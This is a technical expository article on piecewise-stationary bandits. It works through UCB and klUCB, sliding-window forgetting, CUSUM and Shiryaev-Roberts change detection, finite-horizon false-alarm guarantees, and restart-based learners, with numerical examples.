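# Quickest change detection and restarts in piecewise-stationary bandits

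## Bandits whose rewards change without warning

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward without learning what the other arms would have given. In the classical version, each arm's reward distribution never changes. In a piecewise-stationary bandit, the distributions stay fixed for a while and then change abruptly, without warning. One approach combines a bandit algorithm designed for the classical version with quickest change detection, a branch of statistics that aims to detect a change in a data stream soon after it happens while keeping false alarms rare. When the detector raises an alarm, the learner starts again from scratch.

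Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, treat the choice of news article on Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem. Each visit is a round and each article in the pool is an arm. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so an article's mean reward is its click-through rate. Yahoo's logs record the visitor's reaction only to the displayed article. A site that shows only the article with the best record so far may never discover a better one, but continuing to try every article wastes visits on dull ones. An article's popularity also changes over time. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, give the trends that items follow as one reason to doubt a fixed reward distribution, along with patients who adapt to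 a treatment and devices that enter or leave a radio network.

### The piecewise-stationary model

There are A arms and T rounds. In round t, arm a gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu_a(t)$. A change-point is a round at which the mean of at least one arm jumps, and N is the number of change-points. The change-points divide the T rounds into N + 1 segments. Within a segment, each arm's rewards are independent draws from one distribution. The change size Δ is the absolute difference between an arm's mean before and after a change-point. The learner doesn't know when the changes happen, which arms they affect, or how large they are. Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced the model in 2006. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) cites work arguing that the model approximates many real environments well, though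 it fits gradual changes, such as a news article losing a little appeal every hour, less naturally than abrupt ones, such as breaking news making an article obsolete.

For example, suppose a bandit has 3 arms and runs for 20,000 rounds, with 4 evenly spaced changes, so each segment lasts 4,000 rounds. Arm 1 always has mean 0.7 and arm 3 always has mean 0.4. Arm 2 starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after rounds 4,000 and 12,000, and returns to 0.5 after rounds 8,000 and 16,000. Every change has size Δ = 0.3, and the best arm alternates between arm 1 and arm 2.

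N counts the rounds in which at least one arm changes. Besson and colleagues also count the arm changes themselves, a total that can range from N to A × N. In the example both counts are 4 because only arm 2 changes. If all three arms changed each time, N would still be 4, but there would be 12 arm changes. The difference matters for detection because the learner sees only one arm's reward per round. A change in every arm affects whichever arm the learner is playing, but a change in a single arm the learner isn't playing goes unseen until the learner tries that arm.

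The yardstick is dynamic regret, the expected reward lost against always playing the arm that is currently best:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a \mu_a(t) - \mu_{a_t}(t)\Big)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the arm the learner plays in round t. In the example an oracle that always knows the best arm collects 14,800 on average. A learner that plays arm 1 throughout collects 14,000, so its dynamic regret is 800. Against the best single arm, the comparison usual in the classical problem, the same learner would have lost nothing.

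### UCB and klUCB

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, works out for each arm the highest mean that the arm's record still makes plausible, and plays the arm for which that number is largest. Write $n_a$ for the number of times the learner has played arm a and $\hat\mu_a$ for the arm's average reward. In the tuning of Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, the index is, up to a small correction,

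$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{2 n_a}}.$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the plays of an arm pile up and grows very slowly while the arm lies idle. klUCB keeps the idea and changes the bound:

$$\max\{q \in [0,1] : n_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a, q) \le \log t\}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} + p\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

Here kl(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between coins with biases p and q, which measures how quickly flips of the first coin rule out bias q. Garivier and Cappé add a multiple of log log t to log t in their proofs but advise leaving it out in practice. Replacing kl(p, q) with $2(p-q)^2$ and solving for q gives the UCB formula. Cappé and colleagues (2013) likewise observe in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* that klUCB for normally distributed rewards is UCB. Since kl(p, q) is never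 smaller than $2(p-q)^2$ (Pinsker's inequality), the klUCB bound is never looser. The difference is largest near 0 and 1, and click-through rates are usually near 0. For an article with 4 clicks in 80 showings at round 4,000, UCB's bound is 0.28 and klUCB's is 0.21.

In a stationary problem, both learners play a poor arm only on the order of log T times. An arm's suboptimality gap g is the best arm's mean minus its own. The best arm's index is almost always above its true mean, so a poor arm is played only when its own index reaches that mean. Once the poor arm's average has settled near its mean, its bonus must cover the gap, which requires $\sqrt{\log t/(2n_a)} \ge g$, or $n_a \le \log t/(2g^2)$. For klUCB, the same reasoning gives log t divided by the divergence between the two means. Garivier and Cappé prove the klUCB version rigorously, up to lower-order terms, for any rewards between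 0 and 1. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, it matches the minimum that Lai and Robbins established in 1985. In the first segment of the example, arm 2 gets about 104 of the 4,000 plays under UCB and 95 under klUCB by these estimates.

### How a stationary learner falls behind

Limited exploration becomes a problem after a change because, as Huang and colleagues explain, a learner that has stopped playing an arm no longer collects the evidence that would show the arm has improved.

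In the example, the three UCB indices are equal at round 4,000 when arm 1 has had about 3,886 plays, arm 2 about 77 and arm 3 about 37. (Arm 2 gets fewer than 104 because arm 1 still has a small bonus.) UCB then plays arm 2 roughly once in 200 rounds. Suppose the mean of arm 2 now jumps to 0.8. With probability 0.8 the next play of arm 2 gives a reward of 1, its index rises, and UCB soon plays it again. Otherwise the reward is 0 and the index drops by about 0.008. The bonuses now change so slowly that arm 2 needs more than 1,000 rounds to make up this difference, and each of those rounds adds 0.1 to the regret.

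Arm 2's fall back to 0.5 after round 8,000 does more damage. Suppose UCB has by then played arm 2 3,000 times at mean 0.8. Arm 2's average falls to arm 1's 0.7 only after another 1,500 plays, since (0.8 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 1,500) / 4,500 = 0.7. The learner therefore keeps playing an arm that is no longer best for well over a third of the new segment, losing 0.2 per round and 300 in total.

An adversarial problem can make this far worse. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) construct one with a single change. All arms give 0 until UCB has played each of them equally often. Then one arm begins to give 1 and the rest a small fixed reward. The indices are equal at that moment, so UCB breaks the tie at random and picks a wrong arm with probability 1 − 1/A. The small reward then keeps that arm's index above those of the other arms to the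 end, so UCB never plays the good arm again and regret grows in proportion to T. For 3 arms and 20,000 rounds, their bound is about 9,300, with the arm that UCB keeps playing giving less than 0.2 per round. They designed this noise-free instance to make UCB fail, so it shows the worst case rather than a typical run.

### Forgetting at a fixed pace

A learner must therefore forget old rewards if the reward distributions can change. Besson and colleagues distinguish passive methods, which forget at a preset rate, from active methods, which forget when the observed rewards suggest a change. The two classic passive methods are variants of UCB. Discounted UCB (D-UCB), which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, multiplies a reward that is s rounds old by $\gamma^s$, with γ slightly below 1, and discounts the play counts the same way. Sliding-window UCB (SW-UCB) computes its averages and bonuses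 from only the last τ rounds. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2011) introduced SW-UCB and analysed both methods.

The recommended settings are $\gamma = 1 - \tfrac14\sqrt{N/T}$ for D-UCB and $\tau = 2\sqrt{T\log T/N}$ for SW-UCB. In the example, γ ≈ 0.9965, which gives a memory of about 280 rounds, and the window is about 445 rounds. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2018) reports that, with these settings, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{NT}\log T$ for D-UCB and $\sqrt{NT\log T}$ for SW-UCB, treating the number of arms as a constant. Both rates are within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

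Both settings depend on N, so tuning the learner requires knowing roughly how many changes will occur. Huang and colleagues point out that this number may not be known in practice. To avoid needing it, Cheung and colleagues suggested in 2019 running several window lengths and letting a second learner choose among them. Besson and colleagues note that this does not reach the optimal rate.

Forgetting also increases exploration when nothing changes. With the narrow UCB bonus from above, using log τ in place of log t, balancing the indices inside a full window of 445 rounds during the first segment gives about 57 plays to arms 2 and 3. This share, about one round in eight, stays the same however long the segment lasts. Over 4,000 rounds it adds up to about 510 plays, compared with 114 under ordinary UCB.

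Mendelson and Tadmor turn this cost into a limit on the method. Even with at most one change, and whatever the window, the worst-case regret of SW-UCB is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{20}\min\{T,\ (A\log T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\}.$$

A short window forces the learner to relearn small gaps repeatedly, while a long one lets a trap like the one set for UCB last about τ rounds. Balancing the two losses gives an exponent of 2/3. Exp3.S, a learner built for adversarial rewards, achieves an exponent of about 1/2 on the same class of problems, so the larger exponent comes from the window rather than the difficulty of the problems.

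This is consistent with the $\sqrt{T}$ rate of Garivier and Moulines because their bound depends on the gaps, a point also made in *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020). Their rate holds the suboptimality gap $g$ constant while $T$ grows. The regret from relearning is of order $AT\log\tau/(g\tau)$, which rises as $g$ shrinks, and the hardest gap for a given window is of order $\sqrt{A\log\tau/\tau}$. For the window of 445 rounds, that is about 0.2, up to a constant factor, which is also the gap between arms 1 and 2 in the first segment. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate therefore describes long horizons with comfortably large gaps.

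### Testing for a change and restarting

An active method keeps every reward until a statistical test on the incoming rewards gives evidence of a change, and then it restarts. Some passive methods also restart, but on a schedule. The advantage of active methods, Liu and colleagues explain, is that the learner can settle on the best arm between changes, as in a stationary problem. In the example, a UCB learner that restarted exactly at the four changes would lose about 200 over the 20,000 rounds, if each poor arm adds log t/(2g) to the loss in each segment. A learner that always played arm 1 would lose 800.

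A learner doesn't know when to restart, and Liu and colleagues name two obstacles to working it out. Textbook change detection assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known and that data arrive steadily. A bandit learner knows neither distribution, and it runs one test per arm but gets new data for only one test in each round.

Recent work treats the active method as a combination of four exchangeable parts: a test, a sampling rule, a restart rule and a learner. Huang and colleagues allow any stationary learner to be paired with any test, provided that each meets stated conditions. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to arms whose states keep evolving even when nobody plays them. In each round the sampling rule either forces a play of some arm, so that neglected arms still supply data,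 or leaves the choice to the learner, usually UCB or klUCB. The reward then goes into the test for the arm just played. When the test statistic crosses its threshold, the restart rule discards the record of that arm or of all arms, and the learner continues without it. If the sampling is too sparse, even an excellent test detects changes late, and if the test raises alarms too readily, the learner loses records that were still good.

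## Detecting a change when both distributions are known

A change is easiest to detect when the reward distributions before and after it are both known. A bandit learner never has that knowledge, but the tests it can run are adapted from tests for this case. Any limit on detection speed when both distributions are known also applies to the learner.

Take a single arm and number its rewards $X_1, X_2, \dots$ in the order the learner receives them, so that time counts samples of the arm rather than rounds. The rewards follow a distribution $f_0$ before the change-point ν and $f_1$ from ν on. The evidence in one reward is its log-likelihood ratio

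$$z_i = \log\frac{f_1(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)},$$

which is positive if the reward is more likely after the change than before it. In the running example, when arm 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and its rewards are 0 or 1, a reward of 1 contributes ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and a reward of 0 contributes ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92.

### CUSUM

The earliest factory control charts compared only the latest measurement with a limit (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). This method cannot reliably detect a change in an arm whose rewards are 0 or 1, because both rewards are common whether or not the mean has changed. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, and the resulting test is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

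If the change could only have happened at sample k, the evidence for it after n samples would be $z_k + \dots + z_n$. Since k is unknown, CUSUM uses the value of k that makes the sum largest:

$$C_n = \max_{1\le k\le n}\ \sum_{i=k}^{n} z_i .$$

The test doesn't have to recompute all n sums after each reward. The best starting point is either n itself or the best starting point one sample earlier, and the earlier one is worth keeping only if its sum was positive. Hence

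$$C_n = \max(C_{n-1}, 0) + z_n, \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

and the test raises an alarm as soon as $C_n$ reaches a threshold b. With the rewards 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, the statistic takes the values 0.47, −0.45, 0.47, 0.94, 1.41 and 0.49. It was negative after the second reward, so the third starts again from zero. The only thing to store is one number, plus the time of the last reset if the user also wants an estimate of when the change happened.

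Before the change, the average step is 0.5 × 0.47 − 0.5 × 0.92 = −0.22, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average step is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = +0.19, so the sum climbs. For any pair of distributions, the average step is $-D(f_0\|f_1)$ before the change and $+D(f_1\|f_0)$ after it, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example, the average step after the change is kl(0.8, 0.5), where kl is the function klUCB uses to build its bound.

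A threshold of ln 1000, or 6.9, therefore takes about 6.9/0.193 ≈ 36 samples to reach after the rise. A CUSUM for the fall from 0.8 back to 0.5 has a drift of 0.22 and reaches the same threshold in about 31 samples. Small changes take much longer to detect because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change size. For example, a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 would take about 270 samples.

These are samples of one arm, so their number equals the number of rounds only if the learner plays that arm in every round. The UCB learner of the previous section played arm 2 about once in 200 rounds. At that rate, 36 samples would take 7,200 rounds, longer than a 4,000-round segment.

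### False alarms against delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The classical measure of false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, the average number of samples until the test raises an alarm when no change occurs. For CUSUM with threshold $b$, it is at least $e^b$.

Between two resets, CUSUM behaves like the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum leaves an interval, here the one from 0 to b. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recall in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Gary Lorden's work, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer samples on average under either hypothesis. If no change has occurred, a run from a reset ends at the upper limit with probability at most $e^{-b}$, because the rewards that lead there are at least $e^b$ times likelier under $f_1$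 than under $f_0$. On average, a false alarm therefore takes at least $e^b$ runs, each at least one sample long.

For b = ln 1000 this guarantees a mean time of 1,000 samples. The true figure in the example is nearer 8,000, since a run lasts a little over three samples on average and only about one in 2,500 ends in an alarm. Either way the mean time grows exponentially with b while the delay grows in proportion to b. Doubling the time between false alarms costs only ln 2/0.193, or 3.6 more samples of delay. In general, if M is the mean time to false alarm, the delay is to leading order

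$$\frac{\log M}{D(f_1\|f_0)}.$$

The delay also depends on when the change happens and on what the test has seen by then, and no test is best for every change time. The two standard criteria therefore look at the worst case. Write S for the sample at which the test raises its alarm and $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ for an average when the change comes at sample ν. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, and Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, proposed to minimise, respectively,

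$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(S-\nu)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\nu-1}\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[S-\nu \mid S\ge\nu\big]$$

among all tests whose mean time to false alarm is at least M. Lorden's criterion takes the worst change time and also the least helpful rewards before it (the essential supremum, "ess sup", is the maximum apart from events of probability zero). Pollak's takes the worst change time but averages over the earlier rewards, given that no false alarm has occurred.

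*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives Lorden's and Pollak's criteria from assumptions about how the change time arises, which gives a way to choose between them. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the result as a game against an adversary who picks the change time. The worst delay is Lorden's if the adversary can watch the rewards, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only how the test performs. A bandit whose change-points are fixed before the first round is closer to Pollak's case.

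The two criteria give the same worst-case delay for CUSUM. The statistic starts at zero and is never below zero at the start of a sample, so the expected delay is longest when the change comes at the very beginning, whatever rewards precede a later change. Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal under the first criterion in the limit of rare false alarms. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that no test with the same mean time to false alarm has a smaller worst-case delay in Lorden's sense, however short that time is.

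### The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic

CUSUM keeps only the most convincing change time. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

$$R_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{z_k+\dots+z_n} = (1+R_{n-1})\,e^{z_n}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

Albert Shiryaev introduced the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic $R_n$ in 1961 for a continuous-time process, and S. W. Roberts gave the discrete version in 1966. In the example, $R_n$ is $1+R_{n-1}$ multiplied by 1.6 after a reward of 1 and by 0.4 after a reward of 0. The six earlier rewards give 1.6, 1.04, 3.26, 6.82, 12.5 and 5.41.

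Before any change, $R_n$ has mean $n$, because each sample adds one new candidate change time and leaves the expected value of the others unchanged. The mean time to false alarm therefore equals the average value of $R$ at the alarm, which is at least the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 in the example, it lies between 1,000 and about 1,600, since the last reward can overshoot by a factor of at most 1.6. CUSUM with a threshold of $\ln 1000$ had a mean time to false alarm of about 8,000, so comparing the two tests at the same nominal threshold is misleading.

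CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts have similar detection delays when they have the same mean time to false alarm, $M$. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the same leading term, $\log M/D(f_1\|f_0)$, for both. Beyond that term, the ranking depends on the criterion. CUSUM does better under Lorden's criterion, while *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that Shiryaev-Roberts is optimal for an average of the delay over all change times. This average equals the procedure's average delay when the change comes very late, after many false alarms and restarts.

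The problem of minimizing delay under Pollak's criterion had no exact solution for four decades. Pollak found a version of Shiryaev-Roberts, with a random starting value, whose worst delay exceeds the minimum by an amount that vanishes as false alarms become rare. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved the problem for every finite M. The method finds the longest mean time to false alarm that any rule can achieve within a permitted delay, then looks for the smallest permitted delay at which that time reaches M. The resulting rules use the recursion $R_n = \omega_n + R_{n-1} f_1(X_n)/f_0(X_n)$, with weights $\omega_n$ and thresholds that may vary over time. If both are constant, the rule is Shiryaev-Roberts. For one pair of coins, Tajer proves that the varying version has a strictly smaller worst-case delay than any rule of the Shiryaev-Roberts family with a constant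 threshold.

These refinements matter little for a bandit learner, because they change the delay by a bounded number of samples, while the choice of threshold can change it severalfold.

### Why averages suit a bandit badly

A false alarm in any of a bandit's T rounds discards good records, and a long mean time to false alarm does not rule out an early one. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at the first sample with probability one half, and otherwise at sample 16,000, also has a mean of about 8,000. CUSUM's false-alarm times are roughly exponentially distributed, so a very early alarm is less likely than under this rule, but with b = ln 1000 the chance of at least one false alarm in 20,000 change-free samples is still about 92%.

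Both delay criteria assume that the new distribution lasts forever, but in a piecewise-stationary bandit it lasts only until the next change. Average delay therefore doesn't capture the regret from changes that are never detected. If arm 2 rises to 0.8 and returns to 0.5 before a slow test raises an alarm, the accumulated evidence shrinks and the test misses the change. Now suppose a learner is playing arm 2 when it falls to 0.5, and will leave it only after an alarm. Its regret grows by 0.2 in every round until then, so a delay of 31 samples adds about 6, while a missed change adds 800 by the end of the segment.

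*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes the same objection for changes that last a limited time, where an alarm after the change has ended is worth little. One response is to maximise the probability of an alarm within a set number of samples after the change. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) derives the optimal rule for that goal, which combines the evidence for change times within a recent window and compares it with a boundary that depends on the current state. The paper still controls false alarms through the mean time to a false alarm, so it resolves only half of the difficulty.

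### A finite horizon

Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, replace both averages with probabilities, following the way Besson and colleagues analyse the regret of a bandit learner. The test must keep the probability of any false alarm in T samples below a level δ. Its speed is its latency, the smallest number of samples d such that

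$$\mathbb{P}_\nu(S \ge \nu + d) \le \delta_D \quad\text{for every change time } \nu \le T-d,$$

where $\delta_D$ is a second small probability. With $\delta_D = 0.01$, the latency is the delay that the test exceeds at most once in a hundred runs, wherever the change falls. They also require a test that works without knowing T, since a learner may not know in advance how long it will run.

A CUSUM with a constant threshold fails this requirement. Its mean time to false alarm is finite, so the probability of a false alarm tends to 1 as the horizon grows. Huang and Veeravalli let the threshold rise with the number of samples n instead:

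$$\beta(n) = \log\frac{\zeta(r)\,n^r}{\delta}, \qquad \zeta(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} i^{-r},$$

for some constant r > 1. The proof that this works amounts to sharing out δ among the possible change times. For a change supposedly at sample j, the likelihood ratio from j onwards, divided by the rising factor $n^r$, never increases on average while nothing has changed. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that such a process ever climbs to a high level, and here the bound is $\delta/(\zeta(r) j^r)$. Summed over all j, these shares come to exactly δ. With r = 2, the first sample alone uses up 61% of the allowance.

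The bound holds at every horizon at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ the test never raises a false alarm. By the classical measures, its mean time to false alarm is infinite, and so is its worst-case delay over an endless sequence, because the threshold rises without limit. The rising threshold also means that the hardest change to detect comes near the end of the horizon, rather than at the start as it did with a constant threshold.

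The thresholds below are for the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 with δ = 0.01. Dividing each threshold by the drift of 0.193 gives the approximate delay.

| Threshold | Value at sample 20,000 | Mean delay, in samples | Chance of a false alarm in 20,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ln 1000 | 6.9 | 36 | about 92% |
| Constant, log(T/δ) | 14.5 | 75 | at most 1% |
| Rising, r = 1.1 | 17.9 | 93 | at most 1% |
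| Rising, r = 2 | 24.9 | 129 | at most 1% |

Using the second row requires knowing T in advance. The same sharing argument justifies the row, with δ split equally among the T possible change times.

The latency is longer than the mean delay, since it has to cover unlucky runs of rewards. An alarm can be late only if the evidence gathered since the change is still below the threshold, and a Chernoff bound on that probability gives

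$$\text{latency} \le \inf_{0<\theta<1}\ \frac{\log(1/\delta_D) + \theta\,\beta(T)}{|\Lambda(\theta)|}, \qquad \Lambda(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\!\left[\left(\frac{f_0(X)}{f_1(X)}\right)^{\theta}\right].$$

For r = 2 and $\delta_D = 0.01$, the example gives about 282 samples. A normal approximation to the sum of the steps suggests the actual number is closer to 230. Both are much larger than the average of 129, and a regret proof has to allow for more than the average.

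*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) extends the construction to Shiryaev-Roberts by comparing $\log R_n$ with $\beta(n) + \log n$. A sum of $n$ likelihood ratios can be up to $n$ times its largest term, and the added $\log n$ accounts for this, so the test has the same false-alarm guarantee as CUSUM.

### No test can avoid the logarithm

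Since β(T) grows like log T, so does the latency. Huang and Veeravalli show that this is unavoidable. As T grows, with δ and $\delta_D$ adding up to less than 1, every test has latency at least about

$$\frac{1}{K}\left[\log T + \log\frac1\delta + \log(1-\delta-\delta_D)\right], \qquad K = \log \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\!\left[\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right].$$

The argument divides the horizon into T/d windows of d samples, where d is the latency. The false-alarm probabilities of all the windows add up to at most δ, so in some window the test raises an alarm with probability at most about δd/T when nothing changes. If the change happens at the start of that window, the test must raise an alarm there with probability close to 1 to detect it within d samples. The probability can rise that much only if the rewards in the window become roughly T/(δd) times more likely under the change. Each sample multiplies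 the likelihood ratio by a limited factor on average, so the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of T/(δd).

The log T term comes from covering every possible change time. For a single change time fixed beforehand, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a lower bound of $\log(1/\delta)/D(f_1\|f_0)$, in which T doesn't appear. The paper also shows that a uniform guarantee over a horizon requires an additional logarithmic term.

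In the example K = 0.31, and the lower bound is about 47 samples, against a guarantee of 282 for the rising threshold. Huang and Veeravalli also found a gap in simulations with normal rewards whose mean jumped from 0 to 1. They ran 200,000 trials per setting and took the 99th percentile of the delays as the latency. Over horizons from 5,000 to 100,000, the latency grew linearly with log T, as the theory predicts, but stayed far above the lower bound. They suspect the main reason is that the lower bound also covers tests that know T.

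Not knowing T is probably not the main reason for the gap. Any decreasing weights that add up to 1 could replace $1/(\zeta(r)n^r)$ in the false-alarm proof, and weights proportional to $1/(n\log^2 n)$ give a threshold that grows only like log n + 2 log log n, so not knowing T adds very little delay on a long horizon. Two other factors explain more. First, the lower bound uses K, which comes from applying Markov's inequality to the likelihood ratio. Using the law of large numbers instead would replace K with the smaller number $D(f_1\|f_0)$ and raise the bound in the example from 47 to 75 samples. Second, the 2024 simulations used r = 2, which doubles the growth of the threshold. In the simulated problem K is 1 and D is 1/2, so these two factors account for the whole difference in slope between the mean delay, which grows by about 4 samples for each unit of log T, and the lower bound, which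 grows by 1.

In a bandit, the error levels have to shrink as the horizon T grows. A false alarm or a missed change can add at most T to the regret, so regret proofs set δ and $\delta_D$ to $T^{-p}$ with p > 1, which makes the expected regret from these errors negligible. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, therefore require that latency grow no faster than $\log T + \log(1/\delta) + \log(1/\delta_D)$. The rising CUSUM meets this requirement because its latency depends on each error probability only through the logarithm. With p = 2, the threshold at sample 20,000 rises from 24.9 to 40.1, and the mean delay in the example rises from 129 to 208 samples.

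All of these delays depend on having the right $f_1$. A CUSUM built for a jump from 0.5 to 0.8 drifts downwards if the new mean is below 0.66, so it would usually miss a rise to 0.6 however many samples it received.

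## Tests that must be told the smallest change

A bandit learner cannot know the new distribution in advance, so the three tests in this section compare recent rewards with an estimate of the old mean instead of using a likelihood ratio. The user supplies the size of the smallest change worth detecting, either directly or through a setting that depends on it.

### CUSUM with an allowance

The test that Liu and colleagues use averages an arm's first M rewards after every restart and keeps the result, $\hat u_0$, as its estimate of the old mean. (In this section M is a number of samples, not the mean time to false alarm.) From the next reward on, it updates two sums:

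$$g^+_k = \max(0,\ g^+_{k-1} + y_k - \hat u_0 - \varepsilon), \qquad g^-_k = \max(0,\ g^-_{k-1} + \hat u_0 - y_k - \varepsilon),$$

where $y_k$ is the arm's k-th reward. The first sum grows when rewards run above the old average, and the second when they run below it. The test raises an alarm as soon as either sum reaches a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance ε at every step keeps both sums near zero while the mean stays put.

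Suppose the estimate for arm 2 is 0.5 and ε = 0.1. A reward of 1 adds 0.4 to the upper sum, and a reward of 0 subtracts 0.6. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 bring the sum to 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.6 in turn. The average step is −0.1 while the arm's mean is 0.5, and +0.2 once the mean is 0.8.

These steps are the log-likelihood ratios for a rise from 0.5 to about 0.69, divided by 0.82. Setting ε = 0.1 therefore amounts to assuming a new mean of about 0.69, and the allowance generally suits a change of roughly 2ε. If a rise is smaller than ε, the sum still drifts downwards and the test usually misses it. A rise of exactly ε produces no drift, so the sum reaches the threshold only through random fluctuation. With a threshold of 8.5, a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 would take about 500 samples to detect.

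Liu and colleagues assume that every change is at least 3ε. One ε covers the error in the initial average, another covers the allowance, and the third leaves the sum some upward drift.

The bound on the delay follows from that drift. A sum can overshoot h by at most 1, because no single step is larger, so its average height at the alarm is at most h + 1. Dividing by the average step gives the number of samples. If the initial average is within ε of the old mean, and the new mean is $u_1$, the expected delay is at most

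$$\frac{h+1}{|u_1-\hat u_0|-\varepsilon}.$$

Liu and colleagues start from a threshold of h = ln(T/N), which is ln 5,000, or 8.5, in the running example. With $\hat u_0$ = 0.5 the delay is at most 9.5/0.2, or about 48 samples, and typically about 43. An error in the initial average can raise the bound considerably, to 63 samples for an estimate of 0.55 and to 95 for one just under 0.6.

The bound on false alarms is the argument of the previous section with a different exponent. Let r be the positive number for which $e^{rs}$ averages to 1 before the change, where s is one step of the sum (r may differ between the two sums, in which case the smaller value counts). A run that starts from zero reaches h with probability at most $e^{-rh}$. With two sums, the expected number of false alarms in T samples is at most

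$$\frac{2T}{e^{rh}}.$$

In the example, r = 0.82 and rh = 7.0, so the bound allows 36 false alarms in 20,000 samples. The true number is about two if the initial average is exactly right, because solving directly for the expected time to a false alarm gives about 9,000 samples.

### When the initial average is wrong

An average of M = 200 rewards with mean 0.5 has a standard error of 0.035. If $\hat u_0$ is one standard error too low, at 0.465, the upper sum drifts down by only 0.065 per sample instead of 0.1, and false alarms occur about once every 3,000 samples instead of once every 9,000.

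If the average $\hat u_0$ differs from the old mean $u_0$ by more than ε, one of the sums drifts towards the threshold although nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues show that the test then raises a false alarm within $(h+1)/(|\hat u_0-u_0|-\varepsilon)$ samples on average. In the example, an estimate of 0.35 leads to a false alarm within about 190 samples on average. The restart replaces the bad estimate, but the learner has discarded samples that were still valid. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such an error by $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2M}$, which is 3.7% for M = 200 and ε = 0.1 (the true probability is about 0.4%). Halving ε requires four times as many initial samples to keep the same bound.

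A change during the first M samples also biases the average. If arm 2 rises halfway through them, $\hat u_0$ is about 0.65, the new rewards exceed it by 0.15, and the upper sum grows by 0.05 per sample. The test still detects the rise, but after about 190 samples.

On the Yahoo click data, Liu and colleagues set M = 100 and ε = 0.005 because click-through rates change by a percentage point or less. For an article that 5% of visitors click, the initial average falls within ε of the truth only if exactly 5 of the first 100 visitors click, which happens 18% of the time. Their threshold of 200 compensates for this. If 7 visitors click instead of 5, the lower sum grows by 0.015 per sample and takes about 13,000 samples to cause a false alarm. But the test cannot distinguish an error in the initial average from a change of the same size, so a real fall of 0.02, measured against a correct average,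 takes just as long to detect. In their experiment with 5 articles, segments lasted about 15,000 rounds on average.

Liu and colleagues also state bounds that average over the initial estimate, but these are of little use. Their bound on the delay is log 3 × (h + 1) plus a term that vanishes when M is large. In the example that would be about 10 samples, which is impossible because, even if every reward after the change were 1, the sum would rise by only 0.4 per sample and need 22 samples to get from zero to 8.5. The proof drops the probability density of the initial average from an integral, as if it never exceeded 1, but an accurate average has a density far above 1 near the true mean.

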